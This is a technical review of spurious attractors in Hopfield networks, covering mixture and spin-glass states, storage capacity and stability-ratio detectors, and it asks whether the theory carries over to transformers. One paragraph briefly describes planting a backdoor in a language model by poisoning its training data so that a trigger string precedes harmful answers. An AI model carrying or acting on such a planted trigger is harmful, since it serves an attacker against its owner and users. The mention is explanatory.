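# Spurious attractors in associative memory and unintended stored behaviours in transformers

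## Stored memories, attractors and transformers: the basic ideas

An associative memory returns a whole stored item when given part of it or a noisy version of it. The best-known model is the Hopfield network, a set of on-off units (called neurons) with a connection between every pair, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). In Hopfield's example, the memory should return a full journal reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal memory should do so even if the name is misspelled "Vannier". The network holds its patterns as stable states, but storing them also creates stable states that nobody chose to store. Physicists call these spurious states, and for simple networks they can say when the states appear, what they look like and how many there are.

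Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, also behave in ways their designers did not intend. They reproduce passages of training text, produce false statements, get stuck in repetitive loops, and sometimes carry behaviour that an attacker planted. Attention, one of their central operations, has the same form as a single retrieval step of an associative memory. This raises the question of whether a theory of unintended memories in simple networks can help us understand unintended behaviour in transformers.

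Scale is one reason for caution in applying this theory to transformers. Hopfield did most of the 1982 simulations with 30 neurons. The Nobel Prize organisation's background essay *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) gives that network fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, compared with more than a trillion in some language models. A harder problem is that the theory's terms have exact meanings in a small network, but it is not obvious what they refer to in a transformer.

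### A ball on a curve with three dips

The terms come from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to a rule. A system's state is its full description at one moment, and the update rule turns each state into the next.

A ball rolls on a curve with so much friction that it creeps downhill and barely overshoots. Its state is a single number, its position x. The height of the curve is E(x) = x⁶/6 − 5x⁴/4 + 2x², which has dips at −2, 0 and 2 and hilltops at −1 and 1. If a designer wanted to store two items, coded as the positions −2 and 2, the dip at 0 would be unintended.

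Each update moves the ball slightly downhill by subtracting 0.05 times the slope from x, where the slope is x(x² − 1)(x² − 4). If the ball starts at 1.3, a noisy version of the item at 2, it moves to 1.40, then 1.54, 1.71, 1.89, 1.99 and 2.00, where it stays, so the memory has corrected the error.

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. This curve has five fixed points, the three dips and the two hilltops, because a ball balanced exactly on a hilltop does not move. An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that nearby states move to under repeated updating. Only the three dips are attractors. A dip's basin of attraction is the set of starting positions that end in it. For the dip at 0, the basin is every position between −1 and 1.

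An energy function assigns a number to every state, and that number never rises as the system updates. Here it is the height of the curve. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in their tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* that a general system of this kind can cycle forever or behave chaotically, whereas one with an energy function that has a lowest value must eventually come to rest in a minimum or drift along a flat stretch. This guarantee is lost when neuron A influences neuron B differently from the way B influences A. Hopfield tried networks with random connections of this sort, and most runs still settled into a stable state. Occasionally the network flipped back and forth between two states, and in some runs it wandered chaotically within a small region.

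The unintended dip is the shallowest of the three (its height is 0, against about −1.33 for the others), but its basin covers half the distance between the intended dips. A ball that starts at a random point between −2 and 2 therefore has an even chance of ending up there. This shows that a dip's depth doesn't determine the width of its basin. Someone who could see only where balls stop would find three resting places and couldn't tell from this that the middle one was unintended.

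The formula for the curve in this example was chosen to include the middle dip. In a real associative memory, the designer supplies only the patterns, and the storage formula determines the rest of the landscape. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 neurons and started the network from random states, letting each neuron switch on or off according to the weighted sum of its inputs. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, in which on and off are exchanged. Another 5% ended very near one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

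### Spurious, memorized and planted

Those last states are spurious in the strict sense, meaning they are attractors that match no stored pattern. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025), a mathematical study of such systems, calls them "unintended fixed points". But "unintended" also describes two things in language models that are not spurious states.

Memorized text is one example of an unintended stored behaviour. Large language models can emit passages of their training data word for word, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) suggests that the resulting privacy and copyright problems may follow from how the models learn rather than being occasional accidents. In associative memory terms, this is successful recall, since a partial cue retrieves a complete stored item, but nobody wanted the model to store it.

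A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might slip documents into the training data in which an odd string of characters always comes before a harmful answer. Without the string, the model behaves normally. A backdoor is also a stored item, but someone other than the model's owner stored it, and the owner does not know what to look for.

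A tool that removed every attractor with no counterpart in the training data would eliminate the spurious states but leave memorized passages and backdoors in place, because those do have counterparts in the data. Evidence that a model memorizes text, or that someone can plant a trigger in it, is not by itself evidence of spurious states.

A spurious attractor is not necessarily harmful, although researchers treated these states as defects for most of the field's history. Pham argues that when the stored patterns share some structure, an overloaded memory can form new attractors close to examples it never stored, and that generalization begins there. A language model that could only return its training text would be of little use. A spurious state in a transformer, if one exists, might therefore be a false statement or a good new sentence.

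### How a transformer produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the standard transformer design in *Speech and Language Processing*. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the model adds information about the token's position to it. In the original 2017 transformer, each vector had 512 entries.

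The vectors then have to take account of each other. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken; change "tired" to "wide" and it means the road. Attention is the operation that brings in this context. At every position the model multiplies the current vector by three matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, which it compares with other positions; a key, which other positions' queries meet; and a value, which is the content the position passes on. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), wrote the whole step as

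Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a key. For one position it works like this. The model takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by √d to keep the numbers manageable. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under those weights. In a model that writes from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

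Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel in each layer, and then a small feedforward network processes each token position separately. The heads and the network both add their results to the vector already at that position. This vector is called the hidden state (Jurafsky and Martin call it the residual stream). Models stack 12 to 96 or more of these layers, each with its own matrices.

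The numbers in the matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

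A transformer can therefore store content in its weights, which are set during training, and in its keys and values, which it computes from the current text and so change with each new prompt.

### What could count as the state

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, call the ordinary transformer "purely feedforward", meaning that within one run, activity passes upward from layer to layer and never returns. They also warn that "next" in a transformer can mean the next layer, the next position in the text or the next round of generation. Anyone making a claim about attractors in a transformer has to specify which of these counts as the next step in time. Four different things can serve as the state that moves toward an attractor.

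The query vector is the closest match in a transformer to the state in the formulas of associative memory. Attention compares a query with a set of keys, much as a memory compares its state with its stored patterns. But a head makes this comparison only once. The next layer computes a new query with different matrices and compares it with different keys, so each head performs only a single step of the memory's update.

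If we treat a transformer's layers as steps in time, its hidden state plays the role of the ball. *On Transformer Dynamics* (2026) traces this idea back to networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input, so that passing through the layers resembles following a differential equation in small steps. In an experiment that Mozer and colleagues recount, a model read about a man who took his fishing pole and drove to "the bank". In the early layers, the hidden state at that word was a blend of river bank and money bank, but deeper in the network it represented the river bank. This looks like a ball rolling into a dip. However, each layer has its own weights, so the curve changes shape at every step. The process also ends after the last layer, whether or not the state has settled. Krotov and colleagues make this their main contrast with associative memories. A network with ten layers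 has to answer after ten steps, however hard the question, while an associative memory runs until its state stops changing, so reading it later gives the same answer.

A looped transformer removes the first of these obstacles. It applies the same block of layers to its hidden state repeatedly, so it iterates a single map, which can have fixed points in the exact sense. However, the state may never reach one. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) shows that even the state of a simple attention system, with the same matrices at every step, can keep changing in complicated ways without settling. It leaves open how much of this carries over to realistic transformers.

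Finally, the state can be the text itself. The weights do not change, so the model applies the same map from text to next token in every round. But the text grows, and a longer text is never the same state as a shorter one, so "attractor" must mean something looser here, such as a phrase that keeps returning. Sampling tokens at random loosens the meaning further. Hopfield allowed for noise in 1982. With noise, a stable point becomes a small region and is no longer absolutely stable, but the description in terms of attractors still holds as long as the noise is weak.

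None of the four necessarily has an energy function. Pham sees no reason to expect a generic feedforward network's computation to follow the slope of one, and proposes counting any system that forms basins of attraction around data as an associative memory. The proposal has some support, because training each variable to be predictable from the others, which is close to how language models learn, can create basins even without an energy function. The wider definition includes many more systems but does not guarantee that the state comes to rest, so researchers have to look for the basins and measure them in each new system.

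### Four questions for any claimed case

To tell real use of attractor theory from loose comparison, it helps to check whether the system applies one map repeatedly. If it does not, "attractor" and "basin" are figures of speech, and results about stability do not transfer without further argument.

Calling a state or behaviour spurious requires some list of what was meant to be stored. Hopfield had a list of five patterns and could check every end state against it, but no one has such a list for a language model. The training data is the nearest substitute, though Pham notes that comparing outputs with it takes more resources as datasets grow. The data also contains errors that nobody meant to teach.

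A theory of unintended states can be tested if it predicts where or when they will appear. For example, a physicist who predicts that they multiply beyond a certain number of stored patterns could be proved wrong. Calling a chatbot's repetitive loop an attractor after seeing it doesn't test the theory, because nothing was predicted. For diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise, Pham claims correspondences and measurable signatures in the thesis, but does not claim to have shown that spurious states cause generalization.

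Stability can't distinguish unintended states from intended ones, because both kinds are stable and have basins. On the curve with three dips, height would distinguish them, because the unwanted dip is the shallow one. A real memory needs a similar quantity that a person can measure without already knowing which states were intended.

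## The Hopfield network: mixture states and the storage limit

Physicists understand the spurious states of the Hopfield network better than those of any other associative memory, because a single formula sets the connections from the stored patterns, and those connections determine every stable state.

Each of the N neurons has a state Sᵢ, either +1 (on) or −1 (off), and a pattern is a list of N such values. Call the patterns A, B, C and so on, with values aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ at neuron i. To store them, the designer gives the connection between neurons i and j the weight

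wᵢⱼ = (aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ + …) / N

and leaves out connections from a neuron to itself. If two neurons have the same value in a pattern, that pattern makes their connection slightly more positive. If they differ, it makes the connection slightly more negative. This is Hebbian storage, named after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity changes the connections between neurons. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that no single connection contains a readable copy of a pattern, since every weight is a sum over all of them.

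To update neuron i, the network adds up the input from the other neurons, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼSⱼ, and sets Sᵢ to the sign of the sum. It then picks another neuron at random and updates it the same way. Hopfield wrote the two states as 1 and 0, but noted that using ±1, as later theory did, doubles the amount the network can store at a given accuracy.

Mehlig's lecture notes *Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describe a network of four neurons that stores only the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1). If only the first neuron starts wrong, the other three give it an input of +3/4, and it switches back. If the network starts with three neurons wrong, at (−1, +1, −1, −1), it moves to (−1, +1, +1, −1), the exact inverse of the stored pattern, and stays there. The inverse of every stable state is also stable in this model, so even a network that stores one pattern has an unintended attractor.

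### Why the network comes to rest

The energy of a state is minus the sum of wᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ over all pairs of neurons. The pairs that include neuron i contribute −Sᵢhᵢ. Updating neuron i gives Sᵢ the same sign as hᵢ, which makes this contribution −|hᵢ|, its lowest possible value, and leaves all other pairs unchanged. If the neuron flips, the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. The network has only 2ᴺ possible states, so the energy cannot keep falling forever and the network stops at a fixed point. The argument requires symmetric weights because hᵢ measures only how the other neurons affect neuron i, and it gives the whole energy change only if neuron i affects each of them with the same weight.

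It also depends on updating one neuron at a time. Dehghani points out that a symmetric network that updates all its neurons at once can end in a cycle of length two. For example, if two neurons store the single pattern (+1, −1), the weight between them is −1/2. From (+1, +1), each neuron receives an input of −1/2, so both switch to −1. From (−1, −1), both switch back to +1, and the cycle repeats. If one neuron updates first, the other's input then has the same sign as its current state, so it doesn't change, and the network stays in the stored pattern or its inverse.

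With simultaneous updating, a symmetric network cannot have cycles of more than two states, apart from exact ties. Each update produces the new state that maximises the sum of wᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, where Sᵢ comes from the new state and Sⱼ from the old one. Because the weights are symmetric, using the state before the old one as the new state would give the same sum as the previous step. The sum therefore grows at every step until the network returns to the state it was in two steps earlier. If the network then alternates between two different states, the pair is an attractor, although neither state is a fixed point.

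### Signal and crosstalk

When a network stores many patterns, they interfere with each other. Suppose the state is exactly pattern A, and write m₂, m₃ and so on for its overlaps with B, C and the rest. The input to neuron i is then, almost exactly,

hᵢ = aᵢ + (bᵢm₂ + cᵢm₃ + …)

The first term is the signal, which holds the neuron at its correct value with strength 1. The term in brackets is the crosstalk, the combined influence of all other patterns. Two random patterns agree at about half their neurons, so each overlap is close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√N. In a network of 1,000 neurons this is about 0.03, far too little to flip a neuron on its own. But these contributions add up, and with p patterns the crosstalk roughly follows a bell curve with variance p/N, which is the load α.

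A neuron goes wrong when the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds 1. This happens to about 0.0004% of neurons at a load of 0.05, 0.08% at 0.10, and 1.3% at 0.20. Hopfield made a similar estimate for 10 patterns in 100 neurons, using the noisier 1-and-0 form, and predicted that 40% of the patterns would be free of errors, compared with 60% in simulations. With 15 patterns, about half moved to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up far from where they started. Hopfield concluded that a network can hold about 0.15N patterns before errors in recall become severe.

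Other researchers found much smaller capacities because they required perfect recall. The chance of an error at one neuron shrinks roughly as exp(−N/2p), and for all N neurons of a typical pattern to be correct, p must stay below about N/(2 ln N). If every neuron of every pattern must be correct, the bound falls to N/(4 ln N), the figure in *Efficient and optimal binary Hopfield associative memory storage using minimum probability flow* (2012). For 1,000 neurons, these bounds are 72 and 36 patterns, compared with roughly 140 if a few wrong neurons are acceptable.

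### A stable state made of three memories

Crosstalk damages the stored patterns, but it does not explain the extra stable states, which exist even when crosstalk is negligible. They appear when we write the energy in terms of overlaps. Apart from a constant, it is

E = −(N/2)(m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …)

where m₁ is the overlap with A, m₂ with B, and so on. A stored pattern has one overlap of 1 and the rest near 0, which gives −N/2. Its inverse has an overlap of −1 and exactly the same energy, so depth cannot separate the two. Nothing in the formula requires the energy to be concentrated in a single overlap, and a state with several moderate overlaps can also be low.

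In one mixture state of three stored patterns A, B and C, each neuron has the value that at least two of the patterns have there. If the patterns are random, four cases are equally common at each neuron: all three patterns agree, only A differs, only B differs, or only C differs.

| At this neuron | Share of neurons | The state matches | Input supporting the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C agree | 1/4 | A, B and C | 3/2 |
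| A differs from B and C | 1/4 | B and C | 1/2 |
| B differs from A and C | 1/4 | A and C | 1/2 |
| C differs from A and B | 1/4 | A and B | 1/2 |

The state matches A at three quarters of the neurons and differs from it at one quarter, so its overlap with A is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The same holds for B and C. The state's energy is therefore −(N/2) × 3 × (1/2)² = −3N/8, which is higher than a memory's energy of −N/2.

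The last column follows from the overlaps. The input to a neuron is half the sum of its three pattern values. That sum is ±3 where the patterns agree, and ±1 where one differs, because two of the values cancel. The input always has the same sign as the neuron's state, so no neuron flips and the mixture is a fixed point, even though it is not one of the stored patterns. McGraw and Menzinger (2002) do this calculation in *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit* before they turn to a different network.

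The mixture is less stable than a memory, however. At a stored pattern, an input of 1 supports every neuron. In the mixture, three quarters of the neurons receive only half that support, so crosstalk half as strong is enough to flip them. Crosstalk is typically about √α in size, so these neurons are about as likely to flip as a memory's neurons are at four times the load. This simple argument suggests that mixtures should disappear at about a quarter of the load at which memories do, and the exact theory gives a similar ratio.

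### Mixtures of two, five or more patterns

*Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* (Roudi and Treves, 2003) gives the example of a memory that stores a horse and a donkey and receives a cue resembling a mule. A mixed attractor is likely to leave the memory stuck on the mule, when it could otherwise retrieve one of the two stored animals.

In Hopfield's model, a mixture of exactly two patterns, A and B, is unstable. Where the patterns agree, the state has their common value. At the half of the neurons where they disagree, their contributions cancel and the input is zero. If slightly more of these neurons happen to match A, the overlap with A grows and the overlap with B shrinks. All of these neurons then receive input favouring A, and the network converges to A. If the overlaps are written as (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2, the energy is −(N/4)(1 + d²), which is highest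 at d = 0, where the two patterns are equally represented. Mixtures of larger even numbers of patterns are also unstable, because ties occur at some neurons (3/8 of them for four patterns).

A majority vote among an odd number of patterns can't tie, so symmetric mixtures of 5, 7 or a larger odd number of patterns are also stable when the load is very small. Mixtures of more patterns are shallower and more fragile.

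| Patterns in the mixture | Overlap with each | Energy per neuron | Weakest supporting input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a memory) | 1 | −0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.500 | −0.375 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.375 | −0.352 | 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.313 | −0.342 | 0.313 |
| very many | near 0 | near −0.318 | near 0 |

The limiting energy is −1/π per neuron, as McGraw and Menzinger note.

The number of mixtures grows very quickly with the number of stored patterns, p. Any three patterns can form a mixture, and each can enter as itself or as its inverse, so there are about (2p)³/6 three-pattern mixtures when p is large. Mixtures of an odd number of patterns, together with the memories and their inverses, total about 3ᵖ/2 states. Five patterns give 122 states, of which 10 are memories or inverses, and ten patterns give 29,524, of which 20 are. This count omits mixtures with unequal overlaps.

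These numbers don't measure how often a network ends in a mixture. Only 10% of Hopfield's random starts ended in a meaningless state, because the memories had much larger basins than their share of the count would suggest. The count also assumes that N is far larger than p, but Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 neurons, a load of 0.17, so we can't infer from the count which spurious states he found.

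### The storage limit

In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) studied what happens when p grows in proportion to N. They used methods from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which some neighbouring atoms tend to align and others tend to oppose each other, at random. Each neuron corresponds to an atomic magnet, and the weights correspond to the forces between magnets. They calculated the typical properties of the stable states for random patterns in an infinitely large network.

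The simple crosstalk estimate is too optimistic because it ignores feedback. A few wrong neurons change the overlaps with the other patterns, which changes the crosstalk, which can flip more neurons. Amit and colleagues accounted for this with a factor r that multiplies the variance of the crosstalk, so that it becomes αr. Without random noise in the updates, the overlap m with the retrieved pattern satisfies

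m = erf(m / √(2αr))

r = 1 / (1 − C)²

C = √(2 / (παr)) · exp(−m² / (2αr))

The error function erf converts the ratio of signal to noise into the fraction of correct neurons minus the fraction of wrong ones. C measures how strongly the neurons respond to a small change in their input, and the feedback grows with C. At low loads, m and r are both close to 1. As the load rises, m falls slowly to 0.967 at α = 0.138, where about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong and r has risen to about 1.5. Beyond this load, the equations have no solution with a positive m, so retrieval ends abruptly while recall is still nearly perfect.

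Two other changes occur at lower loads. The 1985 paper and its longer successor, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky's *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation* (1987), give the following results for a network without random noise.

| Load | Stored patterns | Three-pattern mixtures | Spin-glass states |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.03 | stable, lowest energy | stable | stable, higher energy |
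| about 0.03 to 0.05 | stable, lowest energy | gone | stable, higher energy |
| about 0.05 to 0.138 | stable, but not lowest | gone | stable, lowest energy |
| above 0.138 | lost | gone | stable |

The middle boundary is more precisely 0.051. Larger mixtures vanish at even lower loads than three-pattern ones. Adding patterns therefore first increases the number of mixtures and then eliminates them, well before the memories themselves fail, so overload in this model does not show up as blends of recognizable memories.

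Overload instead produces spin-glass states, which are stable but have no marked overlap with any single pattern. Amit and colleagues called them truly "spurious". Energy falls as the sum of the squared overlaps rises. A spin-glass state has overlaps of the order of 1/√N with very many patterns, and together these lower the energy as much as one perfect match. Its energy per neuron at load α is −1/π − √(2α/π), which falls as the load grows, while the energy of a memory stays close to −1/2. The two are equal at a load of about 0.05, which explains the middle boundary in the table. At zero load, the formula gives −1/π, the energy of a mixture of very many patterns. Amit and colleagues took this as a sign that mixtures of infinitely many patterns merge into the spin-glass states.

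Between loads of 0.05 and 0.138, the network still works as a memory, even though its lowest-energy states are spurious spin-glass states. A cue close to a stored pattern leads to that pattern because energy barriers proportional to N surround it.

The calculation uses the replica method, which considers several copies of the network, and assumes that all the copies are equivalent. This assumption fails at low temperature, but Dehghani reports that a later calculation without it moved the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Small networks do not show a sharp limit. In the 1987 simulations, overlaps with the stored patterns did not drop to zero above the limit, though there were too many errors for useful recall. Hopfield's 30-neuron network was above the limit at 0.17 and still usually reached a stored pattern or its inverse.

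### Noise removes mixtures but not spin-glass states

Random noise in the updates changes which states remain stable. In the standard version, neuron i switches on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2hᵢ/T)), where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 0 this is the original rule, and at very high T each neuron switches on or off almost at random.

For a small number of patterns, memories are stable below T = 1, but *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) showed that mixtures appear only below T = 0.46. Between these temperatures, the network's only attractors are the memories and their inverses, so a designer can remove every mixture without having to locate any of them. The loss of accuracy is small. For a single retrieved pattern, the overlap satisfies m = tanh(m/T), which gives 0.97 at T = 0.46, so about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong at any moment. Unlearning, which changes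 the weights instead, can also weaken spurious states.

Load has much the same effect as temperature, because crosstalk is also a kind of noise, but fixed in the weights. Even at a load of α = 0.02, three-pattern mixtures exist only below a temperature of 0.14. Spin-glass states exist at every temperature below 1 + √α, whereas memories never survive above 1, so raising the temperature eliminates the memories before the spin-glass states.

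### Results that depend on the model

All these figures are for networks that store random, unrelated patterns and have Hebbian weights and two-state neurons. Changing any of these conditions can change which spurious states exist.

Similar patterns interfere with each other at loads much lower than the limit for random patterns. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 neurons and added an eighth that differed from one of them at 30, 20 or 10 neurons. With a difference of 30, both similar patterns were usually stable. At 20, the network usually had two separate stable states, but they had shifted away from the stored patterns. At 10, the two states often fused into one. Real data contain many near-duplicates, so a single limit like 0.138 is of little use in practice.

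The learning rule matters at least as much. *Efficient and optimal binary Hopfield associative memory storage using minimum probability flow* proves that the same network can store at least one pattern per neuron without errors if an algorithm adjusts the weights until every pattern is a local energy minimum. This is about seven times the Hebbian limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron. That limit therefore comes from Hebb's rule and need not apply to networks that learn by adjusting their weights to reduce errors, as transformers do.

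The type of neuron determines whether mixtures exist. Roudi and Treves studied threshold-linear units, which give no output below a threshold and an output proportional to the excess above it. A two-state neuron responds identically to inputs of 1/2 and 3/2, whereas a threshold-linear unit responds more strongly to the larger input. They looked for mixtures of two and three patterns that were stable under small changes in their overlaps. They found none when the stored patterns had three activity levels or a continuous range of them. With binary patterns, mixtures were stable only in a limited range of conditions, with a fairly large share of neurons active.

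Simulations with 10,000 units agreed with this. Starting from a state that resembled three of four stored patterns, the network with binary patterns usually kept its overlap with all three, while the network with three activity levels always settled on a single pattern. In the binary case, even two-pattern mixtures could be stable, which is impossible in Hopfield's model. Roudi and Treves concluded that stable mixtures are almost a pathological feature of binary coding, and they questioned theories of schizophrenia that attribute disordered speech to spurious attractors. Their analysis covers only symmetric mixtures of a few patterns, so it does not rule out every kind of spurious state. But transformer vectors are also graded, so the result is evidence against applying the three-pattern mixture to transformers unchanged.

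McGraw and Menzinger kept Hebb's weights but gave each neuron two preferred states and let it take continuous values between them. At strong coupling, the spurious states had noticeably smaller basins than in a Hopfield network, even without noise. At weak coupling, a class of spurious states appeared that Hopfield networks do not have. A network's spurious states therefore depend on more than its weights.

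Some states that nobody stored can be useful. In the version of the model whose neurons take the values 1 and 0, the state with every neuron off is always stable, though the network seldom reaches it. Hopfield observed that if the neurons' thresholds are raised, the network often ends in this state when a cue resembles no memory. The state then signals that the input is unfamiliar.

*Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in August 2026) showed that "spurious overlaps", the small overlaps between the network's current state and the patterns it is not retrieving, can increase capacity. These overlaps cause crosstalk but are not attractors, so the result does not show that spurious states help memory.

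In Hopfield's model, crosstalk averages to zero across neurons and acts purely as noise. Benedetti and colleagues used a learning rule that earlier researchers had inferred from recordings in living animals, in which the factor that depends on the receiving neuron's activity has a negative average. Each spurious overlap is tiny, but their contributions no longer cancel and together lower the average input to every neuron by a fixed amount. Neurons that should be strongly active receive more than enough input, so the reduction barely affects them. It keeps many of the others below their threshold, so fewer neurons fire by mistake and the noise falls.

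In their calculations, neurons that should be quiet make up 3% to 5% of those firing above half the maximum rate. Without the shift in average input, the theory gives 20% to 25% and a much lower capacity. Simulations with 300,000 neurons matched the full theory. This network also gradually forgets old patterns. Unlike Hopfield's network, when cued with a pattern that is too old, it returns the most recently stored one, which is a wrong answer but not a spurious state.

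## Telling spurious states from memories, and removing them

Hopfield networks are good for testing detection methods because the researcher knows which patterns were stored. A typical test starts the network from many random states, lets it settle each time, and labels each end state as learned or spurious using only the network's weights. The researcher then checks the labels against the stored patterns.

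Storing a pattern lowers its energy, so at light loads energy can distinguish memories from spurious states. In *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks*, Gayrard (2025) proved that mixtures have higher energy than the stored patterns when there are few patterns relative to the number of neurons. In the doctoral thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, McCallum (2007) stored five random patterns in 100 neurons and found 93 spurious states from 2,000 random starts. All of them had higher energy than the memories, so a single threshold separated the two groups. With 14 patterns, twelve memories were still stable, but most of the spurious states had lower energy than those memories, and no threshold worked. This fits the theory, in which spin-glass states become the lowest-energy states above a load of about 0.05 patterns per neuron.

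Energy can seem more reliable than this when learned patterns are compared with random states that have not settled, as earlier researchers did. Nearly all such states have an energy close to zero, so they are easy to tell from learned patterns. McCallum points out that the test misclassifies stable spurious states, which are the only ones that matter once a network has settled. Hopfield had suggested that networks might take longer to settle into spurious states, but McCallum's simulations showed no clear difference. Basin size distinguished memories from spurious states only at light loads.

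### Comparing stability across neurons

In *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors* (2004), Anthony Robins and Simon McCallum proposed a better test, based on how stability varies from neuron to neuron. A neuron's stability is its state multiplied by its input, Sᵢhᵢ, which is positive when the input keeps the neuron in its current state. In a three-pattern mixture, a quarter of the neurons are three times as stable as the rest. Spurious states in general tend to have some very stable neurons and others that are barely stable.

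The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the network settle.
2. Calculate the stability of every neuron.
3. Sort the neurons from least to most stable.
4. Add up the stabilities of the least stable tenth, and divide by the total for the most stable tenth.
5. Label the state as learned if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

Without crosstalk, a memory's neurons are all equally stable, so its ratio is 1, while a three-pattern mixture has a ratio of 1/3. Crosstalk makes the stability of a memory's neurons less uniform, which lowers its ratio. If the crosstalk follows a bell curve, a memory should have a ratio of about 0.48 with five patterns in 100 neurons, and about 0.22 with 14. In McCallum's five-pattern example, a learned state had a ratio of 0.496 and a spurious one 0.138. A threshold of 0.4 classified every state in a five-pattern network correctly. With 14 patterns, the threshold had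 to drop to 0.2, and even then one spurious state was misclassified as learned.

The original tests used networks of only 32 neurons. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) report that the ratio differed significantly between learned and spurious states, but that the best threshold varied between networks, so a fixed one can perform badly. With four patterns stored by Hebbian learning and a threshold of 0.2, only just over half of the states that McCallum's test labelled as learned were actually learned.

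The method did better with delta learning, a rule that changes the weights only at neurons whose input is wrong. McCallum trained a 100-neuron network on up to 50 patterns, one after another, adding noise during training. At a threshold of 0.2, 98% to 99% of the states that the test labelled as learned had been learned, and the test recognised about 84% of the stable learned patterns. At a threshold of 0.25, nearly 100% of the "learned" labels were correct, but the test recognised only about 70% of the stable learned patterns. These figures exclude learned patterns that were no longer stable, and by the end the network had lost most of the older patterns.

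A designer who controls storage can also add a check code to each pattern before storing it, as Gascuel and colleagues (1994) did in *An Internal Mechanism for Detecting Parasite Attractors in a Hopfield Network*. If the code in a retrieved state does not match the rest of the state, the state is spurious. A spurious state whose code was effectively random would pass a d-bit check with probability 2⁻ᵈ, or about one time in 65,000 for 16 bits. The check can't be added to a network that somebody else has already trained.

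### Prototypes: useful states that nobody stored

When many similar patterns fuse into one stable state, as two did in Hopfield's simulations, that state can be useful. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, call it a prototype. The network never learned this state, but it represents a large group of learned states, and each neuron has the value it takes in most of them.

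Suppose a designer makes 100 examples of a prototype by flipping each neuron with probability p = 0.2. Each example has an overlap of 1 − 2p = 0.6 with the prototype. When the network is in the prototype state, each example adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average to the input supporting each neuron. Together, the 100 examples stabilise the prototype as strongly as if the designer had stored it 36 times. In general, K examples give a strength of K(1 − 2p)².

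An individual example is much less stable. At a neuron where it differs from the prototype, the example supports its own value with a strength of 1, but the other 99 examples push the other way with a combined strength of about 21, so the neuron flips and the state moves toward the prototype.

The 2025 study by McAlister and colleagues used 20 prototypes with 100 examples each in networks of 256 neurons. That is a load of 7.8, more than 50 times the Hebbian limit, so the network could not hold the examples individually. But here the limit of 0.138N applies to the number of prototypes, and 20 is well below it. The prototypes were stable with 100 examples each, barely stable with 50, and unstable on average with 20 or fewer.

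A prototype is spurious under the strict definition because it was never stored, but deleting it would destroy the only usable record of its group. Detecting that a state was never stored therefore doesn't show whether it is harmful.

Gorman, Robins and Knott (2017), in *Hopfield networks as a model of prototype-based category learning*, applied the stability ratio to this problem and found that prototypes differed from both learned patterns and other spurious states. But when they added a second prototype, no random start settled within 1,000 iterations. McAlister and colleagues attribute this mainly to the learning rule, which corrected errors and so treated each prototype as a failed recall of an example.

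Their own method uses the whole sorted list of stabilities instead of the ratio. A simple classifier computes a weighted sum of the 256 values for each of three classes, which are learned states, prototypes and other spurious states. They trained classifiers on states from 10 networks and tested them on 100 new networks. In a typical result, the classifier correctly classified 95.6% of prototypes, 74.1% of learned states and 99.2% of other spurious states.

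These percentages make the detector look more useful than it was. Only 3.4% of the states it labelled as prototypes were prototypes. Most of the others were learned examples, which were unstable in these networks, so a stability check would exclude them. Even among the remaining states, only 44% of those labelled as prototypes were prototypes. Spurious states outnumbered prototypes by 146 to 1, so an error rate below 1% still produced more false prototypes than real ones.

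### Unlearning

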